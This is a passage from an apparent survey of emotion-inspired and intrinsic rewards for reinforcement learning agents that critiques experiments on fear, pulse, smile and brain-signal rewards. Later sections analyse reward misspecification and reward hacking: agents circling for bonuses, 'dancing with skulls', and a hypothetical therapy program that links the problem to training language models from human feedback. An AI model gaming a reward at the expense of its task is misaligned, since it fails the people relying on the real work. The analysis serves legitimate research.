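*A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) defines six appraisals, each a number between 0 and 1. The component that estimates values receives all six as input. The program penalises low coping potential, a measure of perceived control, to imitate anxiety, and high coping potential to imitate mania. The experiments are meant to produce behaviour that resembles mental disorders, so they do not test whether appraisals improve learning.

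Its "novelty" also differs from the versions above, because it measures how far the agent's current choice of action is from random. With four actions, the underlying divergence is 0 if all are equally likely and ln 4, or about 1.39, if the agent is certain to choose one. An agent that has repeated a task until it always makes the same move would therefore have high novelty by this measure, but none by a measure based on visit counts.

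Tiwari's Emotion-Inspired Learning Signals leave the reward unchanged and adjust the settings of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. Stress raises the learning rate, and low curiosity makes the agent act more randomly. Confidence, calculated as 1/(1 + the variance of recent value estimates), reduces how far a single update can change the policy.

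In one test, the agent learned to balance a pole on a cart. After 500 attempts, gravity roughly tripled and the pole became twice as heavy. The table gives success rates over five runs, including results for a maze with a sparse reward.

| Agent | Pole after the change | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 18.6% | 12.4% |
| PPO with a novelty bonus | 25.1% | 55.2% |
| PPO with emotion-inspired signals | 76.5% | 88.7% |

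The gaps are large, but the setup of the pole comparison favours the new method. By the time gravity changed, the standard agent's learning rate had decayed to 0.00001, while stress raised the other agent's to about 0.0018, 180 times as high. Stress stayed high even after the agent recovered, which kept its learning rate at the ceiling. The agent therefore behaved much like one with a permanently high learning rate, which would be the obvious control. Tiwari found that the agent failed with the stress signal switched off, but he gives no score for that test.

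Tiwari also lists a recovery time of more than 800 attempts for the agent with the novelty bonus. This is hard to reconcile with runs of 1,000 attempts, only 500 of which come after the change. He describes a third task, in which the agent must unlearn a rule, but reports no result for it.

*Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) addresses a limitation of the weighted sum. With fixed weights, an agent gives food the same priority when it is full as when it is starving. The paper's agent learns to adjust the weights from moment to moment.

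One network first learns separate values for each objective and can act on any weighted mixture of them. A second network then learns to choose the weights in each state, with a reward of 1 for every step the agent survives. Suppose one action is worth 5 for achievement and −2 for energy, while another is worth 0 and 6. With weights of 0.9 on achievement and 0.1 on energy, the first action has a total value of 4.3 and the second 0.6, so the agent takes the first. With the weights reversed, the totals are −1.3 and 5.4, so it takes the second.

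The main test used a 3 × 3 grid with a fruit tree, which provides achievement, and a box of batteries, which provides energy. The agent starts with six units of energy and uses one per action. It can also ask for help, which ends the game. Liu and colleagues averaged the results over 200,000 games.

| How the agent sets its priorities | Steps survived | Fruit collected | Games ended by asking for help |
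|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, changing weights | 14.97 | 1.37 | 64% |
| Best fixed weights (0.5 and 0.5) | 12.88 | 1.75 | 100% |
| Handwritten rule: energy first while batteries remain | 14.53 | 1.24 | 100% |
| No separate objectives, trained only to survive | 16.00 | 0.09 | 3% |

Even the handwritten rule beat every fixed mixture, so changing the weights clearly helped. Learning the weights helped much less, by 0.44 steps. The learned weights also resemble the rule, since no batteries were left in 93% of the states where the agent put almost all its weight on achievement.

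Part of that 0.44 difference may come from how the games ended. An agent that asks for help with two units of energy left gives up one step it could have survived. The learned agent asked for help in 36% fewer of its games than the rule-based one, which could explain about 0.36 of the difference. If the rules also forbade asking for help, the rule-based agent might do almost as well as the one with learned weights.

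## Fear and human emotional responses as reward

A boredom signal depends only on what the agent is still learning in a place, so it does not reflect the danger of a cliff edge. Fear signals and signals learned from people contain outside information. The designer may specify which events count as catastrophes, or a network may learn the signal from people's pulse, smiles, brain activity or reported excitement. These signals can provide information about the task, but they can also be wrong in situations that their data do not cover.

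### Fear of known catastrophes

Even a large penalty may not stop an agent from crashing. In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) studied deep Q-networks (DQNs), which estimate values with a neural network trained on stored experiences instead of keeping them in a table. Once the agent performs well, crashes become a tiny share of those experiences. Further training then erases what the network learned about how bad crashes are, and the agent starts crashing again.

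Their remedy, *intrinsic fear*, adds a second network that keeps learning from past dangers:

1. The designer specifies which events are catastrophes, such as losing a life in a game.
2. After each catastrophe, the program saves the last few states before it in a "danger" store and the earlier states of that attempt in a "safe" store. The number of states that count as dangerous is the *fear radius*.
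3. The second network trains on equal numbers of states from both stores. For any state, it outputs a danger score F between 0 and 1.
4. The agent learns from the task reward minus λ × F(next state), where λ sets the strength of the fear and grows gradually from zero.

Lipton and colleagues describe F as a probability, but sampling equally from the two stores inflates it. A state equally typical of both stores gets a score of 0.5, even if only one state in a hundred is dangerous.

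The first test of intrinsic fear used a simulated hill where the reward rises with height and the player falls off by going too far. A plain DQN learned to stay safe, but with further training it ended up always moving uphill. Every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 attempts. Replaying catastrophes more often to a plain DQN did not help, so the benefit seems to come from marking the area around a catastrophe as well as remembering it.

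The fear radius must be large enough to give the agent time to react. In a task that involved balancing a pole on a cart, some runs with a short radius failed because the danger score rose only five moves before the pole fell, too late for the agent to recover. A radius of 20 worked.

In three Atari games, fear improved the score but did not always make the agent safer. In Asteroids, fear raised the score and reduced the number of lives lost. In Freeway, the plain DQN scored nothing in a few thousand attempts, while the agent with fear learned to cross the road. In Seaquest, fear raised the score, but the agent lost lives about as often as before.

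### How fear changes the best policy

Suppose an exit gives a reward of 1 and the shortest route crosses a bridge with four states, each with a danger score of 0.5. With λ = 0.5, the penalties for crossing add up to 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1, which cancels the reward for the exit. A safe detour that takes ten extra steps reduces the exit's value by only about 10% when γ = 0.99. The agent therefore takes the detour, even if it would never have fallen off the bridge.

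Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on this loss, assuming that task rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the best policy for the task spends at most a fraction ε of its time in the danger zone. The fear penalty lowers that policy's average reward by at most λε per step. The best policy under the combined reward must earn at least as much combined reward, so its average task reward is at most λε below the optimum. With λ = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the loss is at most 0.005 per step.

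The guarantee is much weaker for the hill, where λ was 40. If the best policy spends more than 2.5% of its time in the danger zone, the bound exceeds 1, the largest possible reward, and so guarantees nothing. This could easily happen, because the reward is highest right beside the drop.

### Learning from a driver's pulse

An agent with intrinsic fear must experience catastrophes before it can fear them, whereas people often react before anything goes wrong. *Q-Learning with Basic Emotions* (2016) mentions an early robot that received reward or punishment based on a person's facial expressions at that moment. In *Visceral Machines*, McDuff and Kapoor (2018) recorded people's reactions in advance, so the agent could train without anyone present.

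Four licensed drivers each spent about 20 minutes looking for the exit of a maze in AirSim, a driving simulator. A sensor on one finger measured their pulse. When people are startled or anxious, the body diverts blood away from the extremities, and the pulse wave in the finger shrinks. In one recording, the wave began to shrink before the driver hit a wall.

McDuff and Kapoor trained a network to predict the size of the pulse wave, scaled from 0 to 1, from the image the driver saw. A high prediction means that a person would probably be calm. The agent's reward was

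reward = λ × task reward + (1 − λ) × predicted pulse size

Suppose driving fast near a wall has a task reward of 1 and a predicted pulse size of 0.3, while driving more slowly in the open has a task reward of 0.6 and a predicted pulse size of 0.8. With λ = 0.25, the combined rewards are 0.475 and 0.75, so the agent prefers the slower driving. With λ = 0.9, they are 0.93 and 0.62, so it prefers the faster driving.

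The experiments covered three tasks: driving fast, getting far from the start and reaching a goal. A collision ended the attempt with a reward of −10. Over ten runs per setting, agents with an intermediate weight such as λ = 0.25 learned faster than a plain DQN and drove for longer before crashing. When λ was very low, the agents stayed safe by hardly moving. In another test, the weight on the pulse signal shrank with each attempt, from 1 to 1/2 to 1/3. Drives were longer than with λ fixed at 0.25, especially early in training.

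It is less clear that the benefit came from the drivers' stress. The predicted pulse size is never far below zero, so the agent gets a bonus for almost every step it survives. A constant bonus would also encourage survival, but McDuff and Kapoor do not report testing one. They did find that the pulse signal worked better than a reward for distance from the nearest wall. This suggests the network had learned something beyond wall distance, though a different formula for the distance reward might have narrowed the gap.

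The network's accuracy is also uncertain. McDuff and Kapoor compared it only with random guesses. The main experiments used the network trained on the driver whose pulse was hardest to predict, and its typical error was 0.189, compared with 0.339 for guessing. If the guesses were spread evenly between 0 and 1, always predicting the average of the test data would have given an error of at most 0.178, slightly lower than the network's. McDuff and Kapoor report similar results with the other drivers' networks.

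### Smiles and the 46% figure

Fear discourages exploration, so McDuff and Kapoor worked with Dean Zadok to look for a signal that would encourage it. For *Modeling Affect-based Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration and Learning* (Zadok, McDuff and Kapoor, 2019), they asked five people to explore a simulated maze for about 11 minutes each while a webcam filmed their faces. Software scored their smiles, and a network learned to predict the smile score from about 64,000 images of the maze.

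Zadok and colleagues call the predicted smile a reward, but they used it to adjust the choices of a separate network that had already learned to steer by imitating a human driver, not for reinforcement learning. For each of five steering angles, the program added six times the predicted smile to that network's score. If the scores are 0.6 for going straight and 0.3 for a slight left, and the predicted smiles are 0.1 and 0.2, the totals are 1.2 and 1.5, so the car turns left.

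Each method drove for 2,000 seconds in total, restarting at a random place after every collision.

| Method | Average drive before a collision | Average area covered per drive | Area covered per second | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random steering | 7.6 s | 108 m² | 14.2 m² | 230 |
| Imitation only | 52.9 s | 727 m² | 13.8 m² | 38 |
| Imitation and predicted pulse | 87.6 s | 953 m² | 10.9 m² | 23 |
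| Imitation and predicted smile | 79.8 s | 1,059 m² | 13.3 m² | 27 |

Press reports said that the smile signal led the car to cover 46% more of the maze with 29% fewer collisions. Both figures are relative to imitation alone, and the 46% is the increase in area per drive. The drives lasted 51% longer, so the car covered slightly less new ground per second than it did with imitation alone. The smile signal seems to have helped the car avoid crashes more than it encouraged exploration.

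The drop from 38 collisions to 27 may be due to chance. If collisions happen at random, two equally safe drivers would differ by at least that much about one time in five. The researchers also used the same kind of coverage test to choose the weight of six.

The images from each method were then used to train another network for tasks such as dividing a scene into objects. With the smile signal, that network reached a given error after about half as many drives as with imitation alone. Those drives were longer, so the saving in driving time was about a quarter.

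### Brain activity as a penalty

*Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* uses brain activity instead of pulse and smiles. Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026) recorded electrical brain signals from people driving in virtual reality. They used data from 20 of the 32 participants, excluding those who felt motion sick or did not engage with the task. When the car in front braked suddenly, a response appeared in the brain signals 300 to 500 milliseconds later, and it was stronger when the participants had to brake themselves.

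A network learned to predict from the images, with 82% accuracy, whether the response would be strong. The agents received the predicted probability as a penalty of up to 1 per step, along with a penalty of 100 for a collision. Zhuang and colleagues tested the agents in CARLA, another driving simulator, using a score that combines distance completed and collisions.

| Method | Emergency braking | Left turn |
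|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 16 | 45 |
| Reward learned from people's choices between video clips | 66 | 49 |
| Predicted brain response | 79 | 57 |

The improvement over standard reinforcement learning in emergency braking is large, but the other differences are small compared with the variation between the five agents trained with each method. For example, the braking scores of 66 and 79 have standard deviations of 39 and 31. The brain signal's practical advantage may be that nobody has to judge video clips, a task that took about ten hours here.

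### Matching players' excitement in a racing game

In *Play with Emotion*, Barthet, Khalifa and colleagues (2022) rewarded an agent for being as excited as an expert player would be at the same moment, rather than for seeking or avoiding excitement. They used Solid Rally, a racing game in which a car earns up to 16 points for passing checkpoints. The data came from 108 game sessions in which players rated their own *arousal*, or level of excitement, from moment to moment.

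Every quarter of a second, the program finds the five moments in the human data that most resemble the agent's situation and averages their arousal ratings, giving closer matches more weight. It compares the result with the average arousal of 27 expert players at that time in the race. The reward is (1 − difference)², averaged over the race so far. A difference of 0.1 gives 0.81, and one of 0.4 gives 0.36.

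The learning method stores the game states it has reached, returns to one of them, tries 25 actions and keeps any better route it finds. The table shows averages over three runs.

| What the reward favours | Final score | Agreement with experts' arousal (1 = perfect) | Share of possible states found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points | 12.33 | 0.11 | 72% |
| As much arousal as possible | 3.00 | 0.10 | 47% |
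| The same arousal as experts | 11.00 | 0.75 | 82% |

The agent that matched the experts' arousal scored almost as well as the one rewarded for points, although its reward did not include points. The agent that maximised arousal spent 60% of its time off the road, probably because players find mistakes exciting. High arousal is therefore a poor goal, but the timing of the experts' arousal carries information about good driving. For instance, to match their excitement at the track's loop, the car has to reach it at about the same time as they did.

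The quality of the human data also matters. Barthet and colleagues report that copying the arousal of weak players did not produce competent agents. Matching arousal does not always encourage exploration either. In an earlier test with a simpler running game, *Go-Blend behavior and affect* (Barthet, Liapis and Yannakakis, 2021) found that arousal alone did not seem to lead the agent to many different states.

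Arousal can also guide the search while points remain the reward. When the program resumed more often from states where the agent's arousal matched the experts', the average score rose from 12.33 to 13.33. With only three runs of each version, this is weak evidence of an improvement. The game is also deterministic, so the program can replay a successful sequence of actions exactly, which would not work on a real road.

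### When the prediction is wrong

A network that predicts stress in one maze may make meaningless predictions on a motorway. Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that their brain-response predictor is specific to the situations they tested. The pulse and smile predictors are not updated while the agent uses them, so collecting more experience does not correct their errors. If such a network wrongly predicts calm at a dangerous corner, the agent receives the same misleading reward on every visit.

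Intrinsic fear keeps learning, but unevenly. A crash supplies the missing data when the danger score is too low, but an agent that overestimates the danger of a place stays away and may never discover that it is safe. Lipton and colleagues prove that the loss from classification errors shrinks as training data accumulate, but only if those data resemble the states the agent visits. Their appendix adds a further loss for changes in where the agent goes.

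Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, tried to teach an agent fear without any fatal experience. A network learned from 38 short image sequences that showed an approach to a deadly area and 38 safe ones. The agent then received a penalty when its recent images were similar enough to the dangerous sequences.

The choice of threshold had a modest effect. Attempts could last up to 150 steps, and averaged 115 without fear, 129 with a low threshold, 135 with a medium one and 108 with a high one. An older version that penalised the agent at every step averaged 61, because dying early ended the penalties. Sanchez and colleagues say their agent can solve the task, but it learned only some caution from the examples, not how to reach the goal. Its average task reward was at most 0.001 in every version, compared with 0.769 for an earlier method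 that started from a known good policy.

Another problem is that the same view can be safe or dangerous depending on what other drivers intend to do. *Brain-SAD* (Rong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) criticises an earlier driving method, FNI-RL, for assigning similar fear to similar states regardless of the action or the wider scene. Its system first simulates how nearby vehicles might move, then calculates fear.

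An agent can also treat its own ignorance as a reason for fear. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, calculate

fear = β × predicted risk + (1 − β) × uncertainty

With β = 0.5, a predicted risk of 0.1 gives a fear of 0.1 if the uncertainty is also 0.1, but 0.45 if the uncertainty is 0.8. When fear exceeds a threshold, an expert driving program takes over, and the agent learns from the program's actions. Large prediction errors lower the threshold, so "curiosity" makes this agent more cautious. The weight on the fear penalty rises when average fear is above a target and falls when it is below.

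Hu and colleagues tested the system in 100 simulated traffic scenes it had not trained on. In versions of these scenes altered to make other vehicles more dangerous, it crashed in 13.2% of cases, compared with 29.0% for FNI-RL and 43.8% for a standard algorithm without fear. But the new system also learned from an expert, and the other two are not described as doing so, so fear may account for only part of the difference.

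Its measure of uncertainty also has a weakness. It averages several models' noise estimates instead of measuring how much their predictions differ. In an unfamiliar situation, the noise estimates may all be low while the predictions differ widely. The calculated fear would then be low just when the agent has most reason to hand over control.

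## How an added reward can lead the agent away from the task

Poor data can make a fear signal mislead an agent. But an added reward can also do harm when the program computes it exactly as intended, if the behaviour that earns the most total reward is not what the designer wants. Researchers call this mismatch *reward misspecification*, and a very small bonus can cause it.

### A loop that pays more than the exit

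Suppose an agent stands next to the exit of a maze. Leaving earns a task reward of 10 and ends the episode. The agent also receives a pride signal of 0.2 for every step on which it performs something it has mastered, such as circling a pillar. With γ = 0.99, circling for ever is worth

0.2 + 0.2 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.99² + … = 0.2/(1 − 0.99) = 20

The value of staying is twice the value of leaving, so the best policy under the combined reward never leaves. The bonus is only a fiftieth of the task reward, but the agent collects it at every step and can collect the task reward only once.

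Waiting one step reduces the value of leaving from 10 to 9.9, so any permanent bonus above 0.1 makes staying worthwhile. This threshold depends on the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, waiting one step reduces the value of leaving by 1, and the agent leaves at once. With γ = 0.999, waiting reduces it by only 0.01, and the loop is worth 200. A higher discount factor makes an agent better at pursuing distant goals, but it also allows a smaller bonus to divert the agent.

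If the pride signal halves each time the agent collects it, the first bonus is 0.2, which is more than the 0.1 the agent loses by delaying, so the agent takes it. The second bonus is 0.1, which makes the agent indifferent, and the third is 0.05, so by then the agent leaves. The bonus delays the task by a step or two instead of preventing the agent from completing it. For this reason, Caron and colleagues warn about bonuses that persist.

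A permanent bonus isn't always harmful, though. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) analyses a simplified task in which an agent must reproduce a dictated sequence of symbols. Adding any non-negative bonus that depends only on the agent's observations leaves the best policies unchanged, however large its weight. Getting more symbols right can only increase the total bonus, so the agent can't gain by making mistakes, whereas in the maze it collects more of the bonus by not finishing. If the task reward is sparse, the proof also requires a discount factor above (k − 1)/k for a sequence of k symbols, which is 0.9 for ten symbols.

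### A penalty that makes quitting worthwhile

A boredom signal that subtracts reward can make an agent stop too early. Suppose boredom subtracts 0.1 from the reward at each step in a familiar corridor. The goal is 60 steps away and gives a reward of 5, and the agent can quit at any time for a reward of 0. Without discounting, walking to the goal gives a total of 5 − 60 × 0.1 = −1, so the agent quits. It would walk to the goal only if the goal were less than 50 steps away.

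Discounting worsens the problem because it reduces the goal reward, which comes last, more than the earlier penalties. With γ = 0.99, the walk is worth about −1.8, and the longest worthwhile trip shrinks to 40 steps.

On the first walk the corridor is new, so the agent receives no penalty and may well reach the goal. The penalty appears only as the corridor becomes familiar, which means the agent could abandon the task just after learning how to do it.

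If the episode ended only at the goal, the same penalty would just encourage the agent to hurry. But the agent can also quit in ways the designer didn't intend, such as by dying early, as happened under the per-step penalty that Sanchez and colleagues tested.

### Three different faults

Both examples show a *changed optimum*, meaning that the best policy under the combined reward is no longer the best policy for the task. More training doesn't fix this, because a better learner finds the loop more reliably. In *BAMDP Shaping*, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) use the term *reward hacking* for agents that settle on maximising the combined reward at the expense of the task. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) state that avoiding this requires the best actions under the combined reward to be exactly those that are best for the task.

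An added reward can also cause *stalled learning*, in which the best policy stays the same but the agent doesn't find it. Suppose the pride signal is permanent again but gives only 0.09 per step, so circling is worth 9. The exit is now five moves from the pillar, so leaving is worth 10 × 0.99⁴, or about 9.6, and is still the best policy. But if the agent found the pillar first and has learned the way back to it from the surrounding cells, it will reach the exit only if five random moves in a row are right. With random moves 10% of the time and four directions to choose from, that happens about once in a hundred million attempts.

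In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), agents receive a reward modelled on bodily needs and can take an extra action that produces this reward without helping with the task. The best policy uses the action once or twice per episode and still solves the task, but agents trained with PPO do not. A noisy TV with a remote control can have a milder effect. According to *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), the TV drastically slowed learning in one earlier experiment, but some agents still learned to reach the task reward.

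In *misdirected exploration*, the agent collects plenty of the added reward without gathering useful information, which the reward was meant to encourage. Lidayan and colleagues explain such failures by comparing the added reward with the value of information, meaning how much more return an ideal learner could expect because of what it has observed. Searching an empty part of a maze has value because it leaves a smaller area to search, while watching static has none.

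The same signal can therefore work in one environment and fail in another. A reward for avoiding surprises, which resembles a fear signal, is useful where unpredictable places are dangerous, but in a safe environment it can lead an agent to stay facing a blank wall because the view is predictable.

Reducing the weight of a bonus can make the best policy for the task optimal again, but it can't fix a signal that carries no useful information.

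### Riding in circles

The best-known case of a shaping reward gone wrong involves a simulated bicycle. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, wanted an agent to keep its balance and ride to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. (Some later accounts place the circles around the goal.)

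Suppose the reward is 0.01 for each metre the bicycle gets closer to the goal. On a circle with a radius of 30 metres and the goal somewhere outside it, half of each lap brings the bicycle 60 metres closer and earns 0.6. The other half takes it 60 metres further away without penalty, so the agent can earn 0.6 per lap indefinitely. If the agent lost 0.01 for each metre it rode away, each lap would earn nothing overall. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) traces several well-known failures of reward shaping to added rewards that are not changes in a potential function. This one-sided reward is an example of such a reward.

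Randløv and Alstrøm also pointed out that circles of a certain size are very stable on a bicycle. Circling therefore kept the agent from falling over, in addition to earning it a lot of reward. Whether circling was the best policy depends on the size of the reward for reaching the goal and how heavily the agent discounted it. An agent that could barely balance might have learned to circle either way.

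A pride signal can have the same defect if it rewards gains in success but ignores losses. An agent whose success rate falls from 0.6 to 0.4 and then recovers would earn 0.2 for the recovery, and it could repeat this cycle indefinitely. Gershman's signed version of competence progress avoids this defect.

### Paying for being nearly there

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) show in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that even a tiny reward for an intermediate step can do damage. Their example has three states, which we can call a waiting room, a doorway and a goal. The goal gives a large reward M and sends the agent back to the waiting room. At each step, an attempt to leave the waiting room succeeds with only a small probability ε. The agent must then pass through the doorway, which gives a reward of −1, and it can choose to stay there.

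With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, a complete round takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or 0.97 per step. If the designer raises the reward for being in the doorway to 5 to encourage the agent, staying there earns 5 per step, while completing rounds earns only 105/102, or 1.03 per step. The best policy is then to stand in the doorway forever, which earns −1 per step under the original reward, the worst possible outcome. Any doorway reward above 0.99, less than 1% of the reward for the goal, is enough to cause this.

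Marklund and colleagues attribute the problem to confusing reward with value. The doorway has a high value because it leads to the goal, but the designer has rewarded the agent as if being there were good in itself. They prove that mixing any fixed share of a state's value into its reward has the same effect in this environment if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

The valence appraisal in Sequeira and colleagues' reward is a mixture of this kind, because it rewards the agent for its own value estimates. The theorem covers only exact values in one small environment, so it doesn't show that the foraging agents were at risk of being led away from their task. It does suggest that the risk is high when an agent can rarely return to the goal but can easily stay in a state with a high value.

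Rewards learned from people can contain the same confusion even if no designer introduces it. In the usual method, people compare pairs of short clips of behaviour, and a network learns a reward that explains their choices. But people often prefer a clip because of what they expect to happen next. Marklund and colleagues prove that if each clip shows a single step and people choose according to expected future reward, the network, given unlimited data, learns the value of each state (plus a constant) instead of its reward.

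Marklund and colleagues describe an example from Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores rooms full of traps. An agent with a reward learned from people had to cross a ladder to reach a key, but it stopped at the top rung and stayed there indefinitely. They link the problem to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method for training language models, and imagine a therapist program for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. The program earns reward whenever a patient resists a compulsion for a minute. A cured patient would bring it no further reward, so it might repeat the one-minute exercise forever. They expect that a developer who noticed this would fix it, but they worry that the program might then settle on some other intermediate step.

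Emotional responses may be especially prone to this confusion because they often anticipate events, as one driver's pulse did in McDuff and Kapoor's recordings. Such a signal is closer to a prediction than to a judgement of the present moment, which makes it useful as early guidance but risky to maximise.

### Dancing with skulls

The best-known case of a curiosity bonus leading an agent into danger also comes from Montezuma's Revenge. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) rewarded the agent for unfamiliar screens. A network with fixed random weights converts each screen into a list of numbers, a second network learns to predict those numbers, and the prediction error is the bonus. The error tends to be small for screens like those the agent has often seen, and the first network always gives the same output for the same screen, so randomness in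 the target can't keep the error high.

The bonus raised the agents' average score from 2,497 to 8,152 points, compared with 4,753 for human players. But Burda and colleagues noticed that once an agent had collected all the rewards it could reliably get, it often started interacting with dangerous objects. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, slipped between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. They call this "dancing with skulls" and suggest that these situations stay novel because they are hard to reach and so remain rare in the agent's experience.

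Part of the explanation may be that the end of a game cut off the agent's future task reward but not its future bonuses. The researchers chose this deliberately, because an agent that loses all future novelty when it dies may become too cautious to attempt anything difficult. Under this rule, a novelty-seeking agent that dies loses only the time it takes to play back through familiar rooms. The researchers also divided the bonus by a running estimate of how much its returns varied, which may have partly offset the bonus's natural fading.

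Forbes and colleagues treat the skull dance, like the noisy TV, as a case in which a bonus changes the best policy. The evidence for including the skull dance is weak. The agent danced after it had collected the rewards it knew about, so it may have lost few points by dancing, and Burda and colleagues describe the behaviour without measuring the loss. Any loss would come mainly from rewards the agent had not yet found, because it could have spent the time searching for them.

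In the same game, an agent given a bonus for errors in predicting the next observation averaged 400 points, far fewer than an agent with no bonus. The game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random, so at the boundary between two rooms the agent could not predict whether one more step would take it across. It ended up going back and forth between the rooms.

To finish the first level, the agent must save two of its four keys for the last two doors, but opening nearer doors earns an immediate reward. Burda and colleagues found that the bonus was too small to make saving keys attractive. A larger bonus might encourage the agent to save keys, but it would also make the skulls more attractive.

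### An alarm that the agent never checks

A reward can miss useful information even if the agent maximises it perfectly and has no other task. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, show this with an imaginary machine. Its alarm will either ring once, after an unknown delay, or never ring. When the machine starts, the agent must choose one of two permanent modes:

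- *Inspection* reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, then turns the machine's display off.
- *Play* keeps the display on but does not reveal the answer. When the agent presses one of two buttons, the display shows the matching digit in a colour decided by a coin flip.

The agent loses no information by inspecting instead of playing. It can hear the alarm in both modes, and because it already knows how the display works, it can simulate the display by flipping its own coins. An agent that plays cannot work out what inspection would have revealed, because the alarm might still ring later, however long it has been silent.

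Viteri and colleagues turn this into a general test. One policy explores at least as well as another if its records can be used to reproduce those the other would have produced, whichever possible world is the real one. It explores strictly better if the reverse is not also true. By this test, inspecting explores better than playing, because an agent that always plays has a worst-case error of 0.5 when it tries to reproduce the inspection answer, the same as guessing.

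Several well-known rewards nevertheless favour play:

| Reward | What the agent gains by playing | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus for rare observations | A variety of symbols instead of almost nothing but zeros | Play, if the score covers a fixed period of at least 64 steps |
| Surprise (a form of prediction error) | One extra bit at every other step, from the coin flip | Play, at any discount factor |
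| Empowerment (influence over future observations) | Control of the digit on the display | Play, at any discount factor |
| Information gain | Nothing, since the agent already knows how the display works | Inspection, at any discount factor |

The rarity bonus is 1 for the first appearance of a symbol, 1/√2 for the second, 1/√3 for the third and so on. Over 64 steps, an agent receives a total of about 24 if it plays and about 16 if it inspects. The surprise bonus is two bits at the start in both modes, but an agent that plays then keeps receiving it from the coin flips.

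An agent that plays will soon know almost as much as one that doesn't. Viteri and colleagues assume a 50% chance that the alarm never rings, a 25% chance that it rings at the first opportunity, 12.5% at the second, and so on. After ten silent opportunities, the chance of a later ring is only about 0.1%. Play still counts as a failure because the test is based on the worst possible world, in which the alarm rings very late.

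This objection weakens the example but doesn't show that the rewards work. Suppose inspection instead revealed a hidden coin flip that no later observation depends on. The display would be just as surprising, so the agent would still play and never learn the result of the flip. Viteri and colleagues also give examples, with only two possible worlds, in which rewards for varied states or actions fail. In one, every best policy moves to an uninformative state and stays there.

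### When a reward does favour better exploration

Even a reward for changes in the agent's beliefs can go wrong, depending on how those changes are measured. Suppose there are four hidden coin flips, with 16 equally likely combinations of results. One action reveals all four flips at once, and another reveals only three, one at a time.

If the reward is the total absolute change in the agent's probabilities, learning everything at once gives 15/16 + 15 × 1/16 = 1.875, while the three separate flips give 1 each, for a total of 3. The agent therefore prefers the three flips, even though it learns less from them. If the reward is information gain, the complete answer gives four bits and the partial one gives three, so the agent correctly chooses the complete answer.

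Information gain works here because its expected total depends only on the agent's uncertainty at the beginning and the end, not on the number of steps in between. Learning progress has a similar property. Viteri and colleagues prove that a reward of this type gives a higher score to every strictly better explorer under the following conditions:

1. There are finitely many possible worlds, actions and observations.
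2. The agent initially gives every possible world a probability above zero.
3. The reward is the change in a single continuous, strictly convex score of the agent's beliefs. Strict convexity means that averaging two different sets of beliefs always gives a lower score than the average of their two scores, so informative observations raise the score on average.
4. The agent maximises the total reward without discounting.

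If some available policy can substitute for all the others, the best policies under such a reward are exactly those that can do so. The first two conditions limit errors in unlikely worlds. For example, with 20 equally likely worlds, an average error of 0.001 means an error of at most 0.02 in any one of them. The alarm violates the first condition because it could ring after any of infinitely many delays. In the alarm example, without discounting, every policy earns the same two bits in total, so information gain no longer distinguishes inspection from play.

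The last condition excludes most practical agents. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, two bits gained a hundred steps from now are worth only 0.73 bits today, so an agent may prefer quick, shallow discoveries. The theorem also requires an agent with beliefs about complete possible worlds, which a boredom signal based on prediction error does not provide. Viteri and colleagues examined a related reward for finding shorter descriptions of past observations. They found a case in which a poor explorer achieves the highest possible total reward. In that case, the designer had fixed the description language before choosing the possible worlds.

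They also construct a score that rewards every strict improvement even with infinitely many worlds, but no general algorithm can compute it. In a small study of three-step policies, a simplified version produced lower errors than a standard belief-based reward in 18 of 22 sets of worlds, with two ties and two losses. An earlier benchmark had produced no wins, and they do not claim the score is better in general. In all of these tests, a program calculated the policies directly from the rules of each world, so there was no learning from experience.

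## Methods that keep the task's best policy unchanged

The bicycle agent could collect added reward indefinitely by riding in circles. In 1999, Ng and colleagues proved that a whole family of added rewards is free of this defect. The designer gives every state a score, its *potential* Φ, and at each step the agent receives

added reward = γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Adding this reward does not change which policies are best for the task. This holds for any potential function, even a badly chosen one.

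### Why the added reward cancels out

Suppose γ is 0.9. An agent can walk from the start (potential 2) through a corridor (potential 5) to the exit (potential 0), or it can first detour through a hall (potential 8).

| Route | Added reward at each step | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|
| Start, corridor, exit | 2.5, −5 | 2.5 − 4.5 = −2 |
| Start, hall, corridor, exit | 5.2, −3.5, −5 | 5.2 − 3.15 − 4.05 = −2 |

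The detour earns more at first but pays it all back. In general, the discounted total over N steps is

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … + γ^(N−1) × (γΦ(s_N) − Φ(s_{N−1}))

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, at the same discount. This *telescoping sum* therefore collapses to

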